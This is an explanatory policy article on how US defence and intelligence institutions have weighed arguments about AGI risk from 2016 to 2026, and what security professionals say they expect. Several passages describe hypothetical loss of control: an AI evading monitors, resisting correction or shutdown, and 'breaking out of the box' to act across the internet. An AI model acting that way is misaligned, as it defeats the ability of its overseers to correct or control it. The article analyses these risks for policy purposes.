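# How defence and intelligence establishments have received arguments about AI risk, and why many still call AI hype

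## The risk arguments and the institutions that hear them

Since about 2016, researchers, company executives and some officials have told defence and intelligence agencies that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become a strategic danger, meaning one serious enough to upset the balance of power between states or put whole populations at risk. Some recipients believe these warnings, while others call them hype, a word that covers several separate claims about AI's power, pace and danger.

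The audience for the warnings is the national security establishment, which consists of the defence department, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the staff of the national security council, the legislative committees that oversee defence, and the laboratories and think tanks that advise them. Most large countries have one. There is more public evidence about what members of the American establishment think than about any other.

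### Three arguments about danger

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president at the think tank RAND, testified about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate's defence committee. AGI roughly means AI as capable as people across most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists five ways AGI could cause trouble for a government. These can be grouped into three arguments, about misuse, instability between states and loss of control, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

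Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a state, group or person to do harm. The argument is that dangerous weapons take skills most people lack, and that an AI system that explains the steps, or carries out some of them, removes part of that barrier. Some people want to cause mass harm, and more of them would then be able to. Mitre called such a system a "malicious mentor". He granted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, but replied that progress in related fields is lowering the practical barriers too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, noted that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than evidence that the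 models would give such help. The review had stronger evidence on cyber attacks, since AI companies had reported state-associated groups using their tools in real operations.

The argument from instability is that AI might give whoever gets it first a sudden military advantage, even if no terrorist uses it and no machine malfunctions. Mitre's example was a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a cyber strike and leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. If neither side can see how far the other has got, each has a reason to rush, and perhaps even to strike early. Mitre pointed out that perceived capabilities matter as well as actual ones, so the argument can hold even if the weapon never works, as long as both governments believe in it. In a slower version of the argument, no single breakthrough matters much, and power drifts towards the states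 that adopt AI most widely and manage it best.

Loss of control is the strangest of the three to a newcomer. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This requires three conditions at once. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by evading its monitors and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use those abilities that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to important networks and permission to run code or move money.

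A machine could develop such a propensity without anyone designing it to be malicious. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and training can give a system a slightly different goal from the one intended. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a far more capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

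Experts disagree sharply about this. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the relevant abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. In February 2026 the review concluded that systems showed early signs of these abilities but still fell well short, partly because they lost track of their progress on long tasks. That last point is already dated, because models now work alone for much longer.

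Reducing one of the three dangers can also make another worse. A government that hides its best models to keep them from criminals, for example, also leaves its rivals unsure what it has. Mitre stressed at a briefing in June 2025 that the problems on his list could conflict in this way, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

### What happens to a warning

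Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Tracing how Washington would handle that announcement is a fair way to see which institutions do what.

Intelligence agencies would collect information on whether a Chinese laboratory had the same thing and whether anyone had stolen the American one. Theft is already a concern, and Congress has told the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, the electronic spying and code-protection agency, to write guidance on guarding advanced AI against hostile states, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Analysts would then form a judgement from fragmentary evidence and say how confident they were in it. They have decades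 of practice doing this with foreign missiles, but an AI model also has to be tested, and the Pentagon's system for doing so is new. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

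Planners on the military staffs and around the National Security Council would ask what to do on the day a predicted danger arrived. RAND rehearses this in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that would recommend a response. Buyers need to know whether there is something to purchase, from whom, and under what contract. The people who fund this work, the department's comptroller and the committees of Congress, need a specific sum and a budget line. Most of these offices cannot act on a warning that gives them nothing to collect intelligence on, plan for or buy.

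The same act brings nearly all of them together in an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose charter AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. Its members include the deputy heads of the services and the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and the budget. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027. Most of its duties are the ones just described: forecasting the technology, studying what adversaries will do with it and planning its adoption.

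The charter also covers loss of control, but only for the department's own AI. The committee has to look at how humans can override the AI that commanders use, and at how to keep "appropriate human decision making". The charter does not cover a system that escapes a company's laboratory and acts on its own, which was the case Mitre had put to the senators.

### Tool, contest, danger

The arguments reflect three attitudes that people often confuse: that AI matters as a military tool, that it matters as a contest with rivals, and that it is a danger in itself, whoever owns it. Mitre's advice contained some of each. In the spoken version of his testimony, he told the government to understand the technology, look for military uses, and prepare for contingencies such as a Chinese lead or a loss of control.

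Many people accept only some of the arguments about AI. A hypothetical example is a rear admiral who buys software for the fleet. She wants AI on every ship because it sorts sonar returns faster than her sailors can. She also argues for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, since she expects the Chinese navy to want the same software. But when a visitor from an AI company tells her that a future system might escape human control, she doesn't believe it. The only failures she has seen in her trials were crude errors, as when the software mistook a whale for a submarine and a technician restarted it.

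There is no contradiction in this. She can grant that AI will become very capable and still deny that it will work against its operators, or that the navy would ever give it enough access to matter. But her view of the contest does limit the reasons she can use. If she fears a Chinese lead because she expects AI that can outthink a naval staff, she can't also dismiss loss of control on the ground that AI will never be that clever. She has to argue about propensity and access. (If all she expects is better sonar, she escapes the difficulty, since a narrow tool can win a battle without being able to plan anything.)

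*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, sorts opinion into "boomers", who expect AI to remain a useful technology under human control; "doomers", who expect catastrophe; and "groomers", who think that nobody can stop AGI but that careful management could make it a blessing. Labels like these hide differences within a group. The admiral counts as a boomer, but so do people who think AI will soon stall. Some doomers fear that an authoritarian state will win the race, which can lead them to favour speed, while others fear the machine itself, which can lead them to favour delay. Surveys such as the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, a 2026 study of national security professionals, are ambiguous in the same way, because someone with any of the three attitudes can agree that AI is a serious security matter.

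### What counts as AGI, and whether it is coming soon

AGI usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far above human ability in all or nearly all fields. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Definitions vary, though. Mitre's definition of AGI included both "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", and Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. According to the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind distinguishes them sharply, reserving "superintelligence" for AI that consistently beats large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years.

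American law has not settled what AGI means. In July 2025 Senator Rounds, who had chaired the hearing where Mitre testified, introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, *S. 2604*, 2025). The version that became law in December gave the committee a vaguer name. It still tells the committee to forecast technologies that could lead to AGI, but its list of definitions omits the term. A definition might not have helped much. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable".

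If the admiral asks her staff in December 2026 whether AGI is coming soon, the answer will depend on how they define it. *Position*, a Google paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), replaces the single threshold with levels of performance, generality and autonomy. On that scale, the large models of 2023 already counted as "emerging AGI", so an aide who uses it would say that AGI came three years ago. A second aide might use the definition of "minimal AGI" given by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which is AI that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. In November Legg raised the chance of that before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reported, so this aide would say "probably, within about a year". A third might mean "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg also forecast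 this, expecting it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, so the third aide would say "some time in the 2030s, perhaps".

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is demanding and the date is early, so the forecasters here also disagree about the pace.

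"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Eli Lifland of the same group wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz also quotes, an OpenAI employee observed that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean that people will gradually matter less. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction, defining loss of control as systems actively undermining oversight and treating its slow erosion through over-reliance on AI as a separate case. An official who dismisses "loss of control within a year" because it suggests robots in the streets has probably misunderstood the speaker's claim.

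### AI capability in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a week, provided the answers can be checked; most of these tasks are in software. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI is speeding up its own development, though humans still direct the research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders cannot fully check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI is weaker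 at work that requires judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that in messy everyday work AI completes far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply.

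## How the arguments reached defence and intelligence agencies, 2016 to 2025

In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, but no program could then write a usable page of prose. Later that year the White House asked whether the government should worry about machines as clever as people. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops, including one on safety and control, and invited written comments.

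MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces parts of letters sent to the White House by some of the people most worried about AI's long-term risks. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI. One of its researchers, Andrew Critch, asked for AI scientists to learn the habits of security engineers, who try to break their own systems before anyone else does. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, sent four research topics that he considered ready for funding. One was how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption when an interruption would reduce its future reward. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, a defence contractor, sent one of the gloomiest letters, which said that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

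Other correspondents told the White House not to worry. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, reported that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs.

In October the officials published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed with what they took to be the consensus of industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away. They argued that worry about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should fix the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

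That reasoning is sensible if AGI is decades away, because practice on current problems builds skill for later ones, but it works less well if AGI is only a few years away. A government that expected AGI in three years would need to guard laboratories against spies and rehearse emergencies, which the ordinary problems of 2016 did not require. President Obama, like the officials, thought there was time. He told *Wired* that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and that later generations would see general AI coming and could work out what to do.

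The same White House report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Mitre and Predd have since written that a decade ago few people believed AGI would arrive in their lifetime, which describes officials better than it describes the researchers in that survey.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government since 1960. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked the group about AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reprints the request at the back. The request shows that the office was interested in AGI mainly because it wanted to have the technology. Its robots worked in orderly settings but failed in the disorderly ones that matter in war.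 To build better robots, the office wrote, "we must develop the science base" for AGI.

Only the last of its four questions concerned danger. It referred to a 2015 open letter on AI, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The office asked whether anyone could trust such machines or verify that they would do what people wanted.

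The panel answered "Generally speaking, no" to the question of whether there had been the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence. It wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It called AGI "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission" and recommended that the defence department's spending on AGI research be "modest". Existing weapons, such as an unmanned strike aircraft that could land on a carrier, followed complicated rules, and the panel did not think them even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

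The panel was much less reassuring on the fourth question. It called the verification of AI systems "immature" and devoted a chapter to the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and accountability. Deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most of the recent progress, failed in ways that people had little intuition for. The panel thought this could be a serious obstacle to using them in war.

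This second judgement has held up, but the one about AGI has not. JASON treated AGI as a separate field of research, with few people and little money, and saw no revolution there. It expected deep networks, which it admired in other areas, to affect AGI "only modestly", but today's most capable general-purpose models are deep networks. The panel observed that every success in AI moved the boundary between AI and AGI, but did not treat this as a warning. Its evidence was also narrow, because all its briefings were unclassified and most came from academics.

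Readers could easily come away with a stronger claim than the panel had made. In January 2017 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by atomic scientists in 1945, wrote that a robot revolt was a long way off and might never happen outside fiction.

### The AI commission

The next channel was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. The other 13 members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, who later ran RAND. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the law required the commissioners to study topics including competitiveness, technological advantage, the workforce, the risks of military use and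 the "future evolution of AI". The last topic allowed them to discuss AGI but did not require it.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI, three organisations concerned with extreme risks, asked them to. (CHAI is a research centre at Berkeley that works on making AI provably beneficial.) In September 2020 they sent the commission a long letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. Most of the letter is about other subjects, such as pandemics, climate change, arms races, accidental escalation between automated weapons, and the temptation to field systems before they are safe. It also warns that AI in power grids or nuclear command could fail because its objectives did not match human goals.

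AGI comes up on the thirteenth page, in a recommendation about intelligence forecasts. The organisations complained that *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecast, had treated AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue. They wanted forecasters to give emerging technologies more weight, and said AGI, which might arrive "in coming years or decades", deserved particular attention because of its great risk and uncertainty.

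NSCAI's draft of January 2021 had one paragraph on more general AI. The commission wrote that such AI would have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It held that the United States should nevertheless keep working towards it. The final version came out in March, and its background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept a passage under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The passage opens with the gap between the narrow skills of existing AI and what humans can do.

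The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the only part many busy officials would read, contains nothing on general AI or loss of control. The commissioners warned there that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 and $32 billion a year for non-defence research by 2026. They also addressed several nearer dangers, asking for a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, for talks with rivals about crises, and for biosecurity to become a top priority, a subject the three organisations had also pressed. But they discussed unreliable AI largely as an obstacle to adoption, since leaders won't adopt systems that behave unpredictably and Congress won't fund them.

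The trade press understood the commission's message. FedScoop summarized the final report's more than 700 pages in the headline *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*.

The commission seems to have influenced the government more than any other channel before 2024, partly because it sent recommendations as it went along. Congress had written some of them into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report appeared. The commission also supplied draft laws and executive orders, so officials who agreed had a text ready to sign. Nobody had prepared anything comparable for AGI, and it is hard to see what a draft law about a breakthrough decades away would have contained.

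### Chips, Gladstone and the 2024 memorandum

Beliefs about AGI may have influenced US policy before officials discussed them openly. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, publicly citing Chinese weapons and surveillance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds another motive, a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, officials were already acting on the argument from rivalry while the White House's formal position was still that AGI was far away. But this motive is hard to prove, because a government that only wanted to slow Chinese missile design would also have had good reason to restrict the same chips.

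Around the same time, the State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a small firm that briefed officials about AI. Three writers consulted more than 200 people for the study, which was published in March 2024. They warned that AI could be used as a weapon or escape human control, and thought competition between laboratories made both dangers worse. In the worst case, they wrote, AI could be an "extinction-level threat to the human species", a phrase that OODA Loop, a technology and security site, quoted from *TIME*'s account. They compared AGI's power to destabilise global security with that of the first nuclear weapons.

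The State Department had paid for the study but did not endorse it, and the report carries a notice that its views are not those of the department or the government. Headlines about a "government-commissioned" warning tended to omit this. One of the report's proposals would have made it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Unlike most earlier warnings, this was a specific request, but it would have required Congress to limit an industry that the AI commission had just told it to speed up, and Congress did not pass it.

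The National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, was of another kind, since it gave orders to agencies. White House staff, Teddy Collins among them, had drafted it. Most of it concerned keeping the American lead and getting AI into the hands of soldiers and analysts. But it also told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine at least two frontier models within 180 days and before their release, if the companies agreed. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day.)

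The memorandum required the institute to test whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, which were familiar concerns. The institute also had to test whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, and whether it could automate the making of other models with such abilities. These last two questions are about loss of control, though the memorandum framed them as testing requirements. The National Security Agency had to run classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers.

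By late 2024 a government office had a deadline for work on part of the long-term worry. The arrangement was fragile because the companies took part voluntarily and a president can withdraw a memorandum. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. In June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but left it responsible for testing models.

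### AGI becomes a security subject

The memorandum covered frontier models, but outside government, people were increasingly discussing AGI by name in 2024. Much of the security argument came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its team working on how to control superintelligent AI.

He wrote that between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's models had gone from roughly the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school pupil. He attributed this progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and fixes that let models use abilities they already had, such as giving them tools. All three were still advancing at a pace he thought he could estimate, so he considered another jump of the same size plausible by 2027. That jump would produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.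 Companies could then run huge numbers of copies, which might fit ten years of progress into one and lead to superintelligence.

He then argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that the laboratories protected their secrets so poorly that China could steal them. He concluded that the government would have to step in. According to *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, he proposed that the government eventually forbid private companies to work on transformative AI and instead fund an "AGI Manhattan Project".

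Judging by METR's findings at Anthropic, the forecast about research has held up fairly well so far. The weakest step in the argument is from faster research to decisive military power, because armies need factories, fuel, trained people and time to test things, none of which has to improve as fast as software. Defence readers still had reasons to find the essay more usable than the warnings of 2016, since it contained an enemy, secrets to guard and a famous wartime programme to copy.

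In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority, but they recommended nothing on the safety or testing of AI.

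The shared Manhattan Project analogy is only weak evidence that they got the idea from Aschenbrenner, because people in Washington often use that analogy when they want something large built quickly.

People who had worked on the AI commission give a clearer sign of changing opinion. After it closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank led by Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director. The commission's draft of January 2021 had put breakthroughs in general AI decades away, but in a January 2025 memo, SCSP (2025) expected "the next level of AGI" within the year.

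SCSP was using the scale by Morris and colleagues, on which the chatbots of 2023 already counted as "emerging" AGI. The next level meant AI about as good as a typical skilled adult at most mental tasks. Even by that definition, the prediction was a drastic change of view. SCSP's evidence for the date was thin. It cited only a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an obvious interest in the answer, and an article by Bajraktari himself.

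### RAND's five problems

RAND presented AGI to the Senate's defence committee in a form that planners could use. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a list of five problems that AGI poses in February 2025, a month before Mitre testified. His opening example, a laboratory that can suddenly supply a million expert programmers, can illustrate all five.

**Wonder weapons.** If the owner set the million programmers to work on an enemy's networks, they might make possible what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike". He thought such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions and could then spread to others. The strike he described would stop the enemy from retaliating by cyber attack, but he did not argue that it would disable missiles or submarines. The enemy might still have its nuclear weapons, so the advantage would be less decisive than the phrase suggests.

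**Systemic shifts.** The programmers might instead spread through the armed forces, writing software for everything. Mitre named three military contests in which the balance could change: hiding against finding, precision against mass, and central against dispersed command. For example, better software for interpreting sensor data would favour the finder and leave mobile missile launchers with fewer places to hide. Here he relied on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If Horowitz is right about AI, this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a Manhattan Project, because a country could win the race to AGI and still lose its advantage to a rival whose army learned to use it faster.

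**Empowered nonexperts.** A criminal or terrorist could use the same service as a "malicious mentor". A million programmers could explain to an amateur how to write virulent malware, or write it for them. Mitre noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, could take over some of the practical work.

**Artificial entities.** Mitre, from a think tank, asked the senators on the defence committee to imagine an AGI that could "break out of the box" and act across the internet on its own. In the extreme case, humans would lose control of a machine that resisted being switched off. For this he cited, in a footnote, testimony that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had given to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023.

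The laboratory's announcement could cause instability, because other governments would hear it too and would not know whether the million programmers were real or what they were doing. Mitre compared the danger to the Cold War, when each side feared that a misreading by the other would set off an attack.

The list is useful to a bureaucracy because defence officials already recognise four of the five problems: a new weapon, a shift in the balance of power, proliferation and an arms race. An official can take those four seriously and quietly set aside the fifth, artificial entities. Mitre suggested that the Pentagon use all five to check its next National Defense Strategy. In his spoken remarks he added that, unlike with the bomb, the government isn't developing the technology itself, so its people would have to get hold of the models and experiment with them to know what they were dealing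 with. He presented the list again at a briefing in June. According to NSI, a research firm that works for the Pentagon, he stressed there that AGI did not yet exist but might come soon enough to plan for.

### Did the worriers keep quiet?

Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon and was one of the Gladstone report's three writers, has offered another explanation of why Washington took so long. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to technologists, Beall (2025) recalled that many people, including some in the room, had once believed it dangerous to engage Washington on AGI. They called it an "info hazard", meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. They presumably feared that officials who learned how powerful AGI could be would want to have it first, and so start the race that the advocates hoped to avoid. The recommendation of November 2024 suggests that this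 fear was reasonable. Beall thought that, because of this reluctance to engage, many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or discounted the possibility.

A good deal of evidence counts against the idea that silence was a firm rule, including letters from the organisations one would expect to have followed it. In 2016 MIRI and Bostrom wrote publicly to the White House about AGI and how to control it. FLI's open letter reached the Pentagon, whose research office quoted its concerns to JASON. In 2018 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, put "loss of control" in the subtitle of a think-tank paper on military technology, although he mostly meant accidents and sabotage. FLI and its partners wrote to the AI commission in 2020.

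However, Beall was describing an attitude he had met in person, and people who decide not to send a letter leave little record of it. The 2020 letter, which was sent, is consistent with his account. It is long and detailed but mentions AGI in only one sentence, well after climate change. That might reflect caution about starting a race. It might equally reflect tact, since the writers wanted a commission of executives and former officials to take them seriously, or they may have thought the other dangers were more urgent.

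Beall's phrase covers both officials who had never heard the argument and officials who had heard it and disagreed. Silence among advocates could account only for the first group. The White House staff of 2016 and the JASON panel had read the warnings and discounted them, largely because most AI researchers did. More visits from MIRI would probably not have changed that while Smith, writing for the researchers' own association, was telling the White House the opposite. At senior levels, scepticism among scientists delayed the argument more than silence among advocates did. Beall still seems to be right that such an attitude existed and that it held the argument back, most likely among the hundreds of middle-ranking officials and congressional staff whom nobody briefed.

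### A committee in law

By 2025 advocates were no longer avoiding Washington. On 18 September they met in the Capitol for a forum on AGI and national security, which the Federation of American Scientists ran with FLI and described in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Eight years earlier the federation had told its readers that a robot revolt might never happen outside fiction. It was now asking what warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and more autonomous.

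Three months later, AGI entered defence law through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee is made up of senior officials, and its duties include forecasting the technologies that could lead to AGI. Congress settled for this committee rather than taking up the proposed Manhattan Project.

The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, whose findings are due to Congress on 31 January 2027. The committee will dissolve at the end of that year unless Congress extends it. Congress wanted a forecast within about 13 months, which shows how much official expectations had changed since 2016, when a president could treat general AI as a matter for his grandchildren's generation.

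Very little is publicly known about the committee's work because its main product, the report to Congress, is not due until January. In 2026 the government dealt with advanced AI mainly outside the committee, with the White House issuing orders and reaching agreements directly with the companies.

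## What American security professionals say they believe

The steering committee's report may reveal what the Pentagon officially expects from AGI, but until 2026 there was hardly any public data on what people in the security establishment themselves believe. In September of that year the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the fullest survey so far. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who serve in the US government, used to serve in it, or work closely with it.

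### Who answered

The institute invited 350 people, whom it found through its professional contacts and respondents' suggestions. It collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Most respondents filled in an online form of more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 answered in an interview. The institute offered $150 to those who finished.

Of the 111 professionals, 87 per cent had government service, with a median of ten years. Nearly half of these had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals. Almost all (93 per cent) had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More than half listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise,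 but only 16 per cent listed intelligence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the work and was not neutral, having pressed the government about AGI for years. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. The two institutes launched the survey project the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), already said that AI was "advancing faster than our ability to govern it". Work on the questions began in January 2026.

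FLI, the survey's sponsor, has strong views, but that does not make the answers false. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting predictions, advised on the questions and supplied two of the four authors. The authors describe the survey's weaknesses frankly. If FLI's involvement affected the results, it more likely did so through the choice of subjects, which include a good deal about catastrophe, and through who was willing to spend 40 minutes on them.

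### What they expect

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 63% said by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most gave lower figures |
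| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
| What are the top three AI threats to US security? | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39%; security holes in AI systems 39% |
| Should speed or safety come first? | Balanced 38%; safety 32%; speed 29% |

The AGI dates are very early compared with the AI commission's view in 2021, even though the institute defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is more than Legg's "minimal AGI" requires. But the dates are imprecise. The institute asked each person for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having arrived. Seventeen people, about one in seven, gave years that were out of order, and the institute kept only their middle answer. If that many respondents had trouble with the format,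 a median of 2032 means something like "the early 2030s".

All three arguments that Mitre took to the Senate have supporters here, and misuse has the most, with a lead of 21 points. The institute showed everyone the threats in the same order, which can favour those early in the list, but order alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Among the 25 people who answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 per cent thought that AI already made bioweapons meaningfully more likely or would do so within three years. On instability, 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to lower that risk. Loss of control divided people more, and 39 per cent ranked the gradual version of it among the top threats.

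Few respondents would strongly put either speed (2 per cent) or safety (12 per cent) first. Almost all (96 per cent) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Just 10 per cent said developers should prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

The Institute for Security and Technology asked people to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI and to say how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. In the most quoted result, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, or under a third of all who took part. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gave the percentage but not the number of people it was based on.

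"At or above" is also generous, because people chose ranges and not exact numbers. Someone who estimated the risk at 2 per cent and would tolerate 4 per cent could have chosen the same range for both and been counted as "at" the limit, though their estimate was only half of it. About 25 of the 56, or 45 per cent, put the risk in a higher range than their limit, which is still remarkable given that their government is adopting the technology as fast as it can.

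A minority objected to predicting when AGI would arrive at all. One respondent did not think that AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the security agencies could improve their capabilities without deciding whether AGI was likely, and some suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this minority vocal but give no count. Objectors had little chance to express their view outside the comment boxes, since a question about the year of AGI's arrival presupposes the concept. At least one respondent doubted AI's abilities but still worried about its dangers, commenting that the country was vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating the risks.

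### The 239 who did not answer

About 89 of the 111 respondents expect AGI by 2035. The other 239 people invited did not complete the survey, and their views are unknown. The share of all 350 invitees who expect AGI by 2035 could therefore be anywhere from about 25 per cent, if none of the 239 do, to about 94 per cent, if all of them do.

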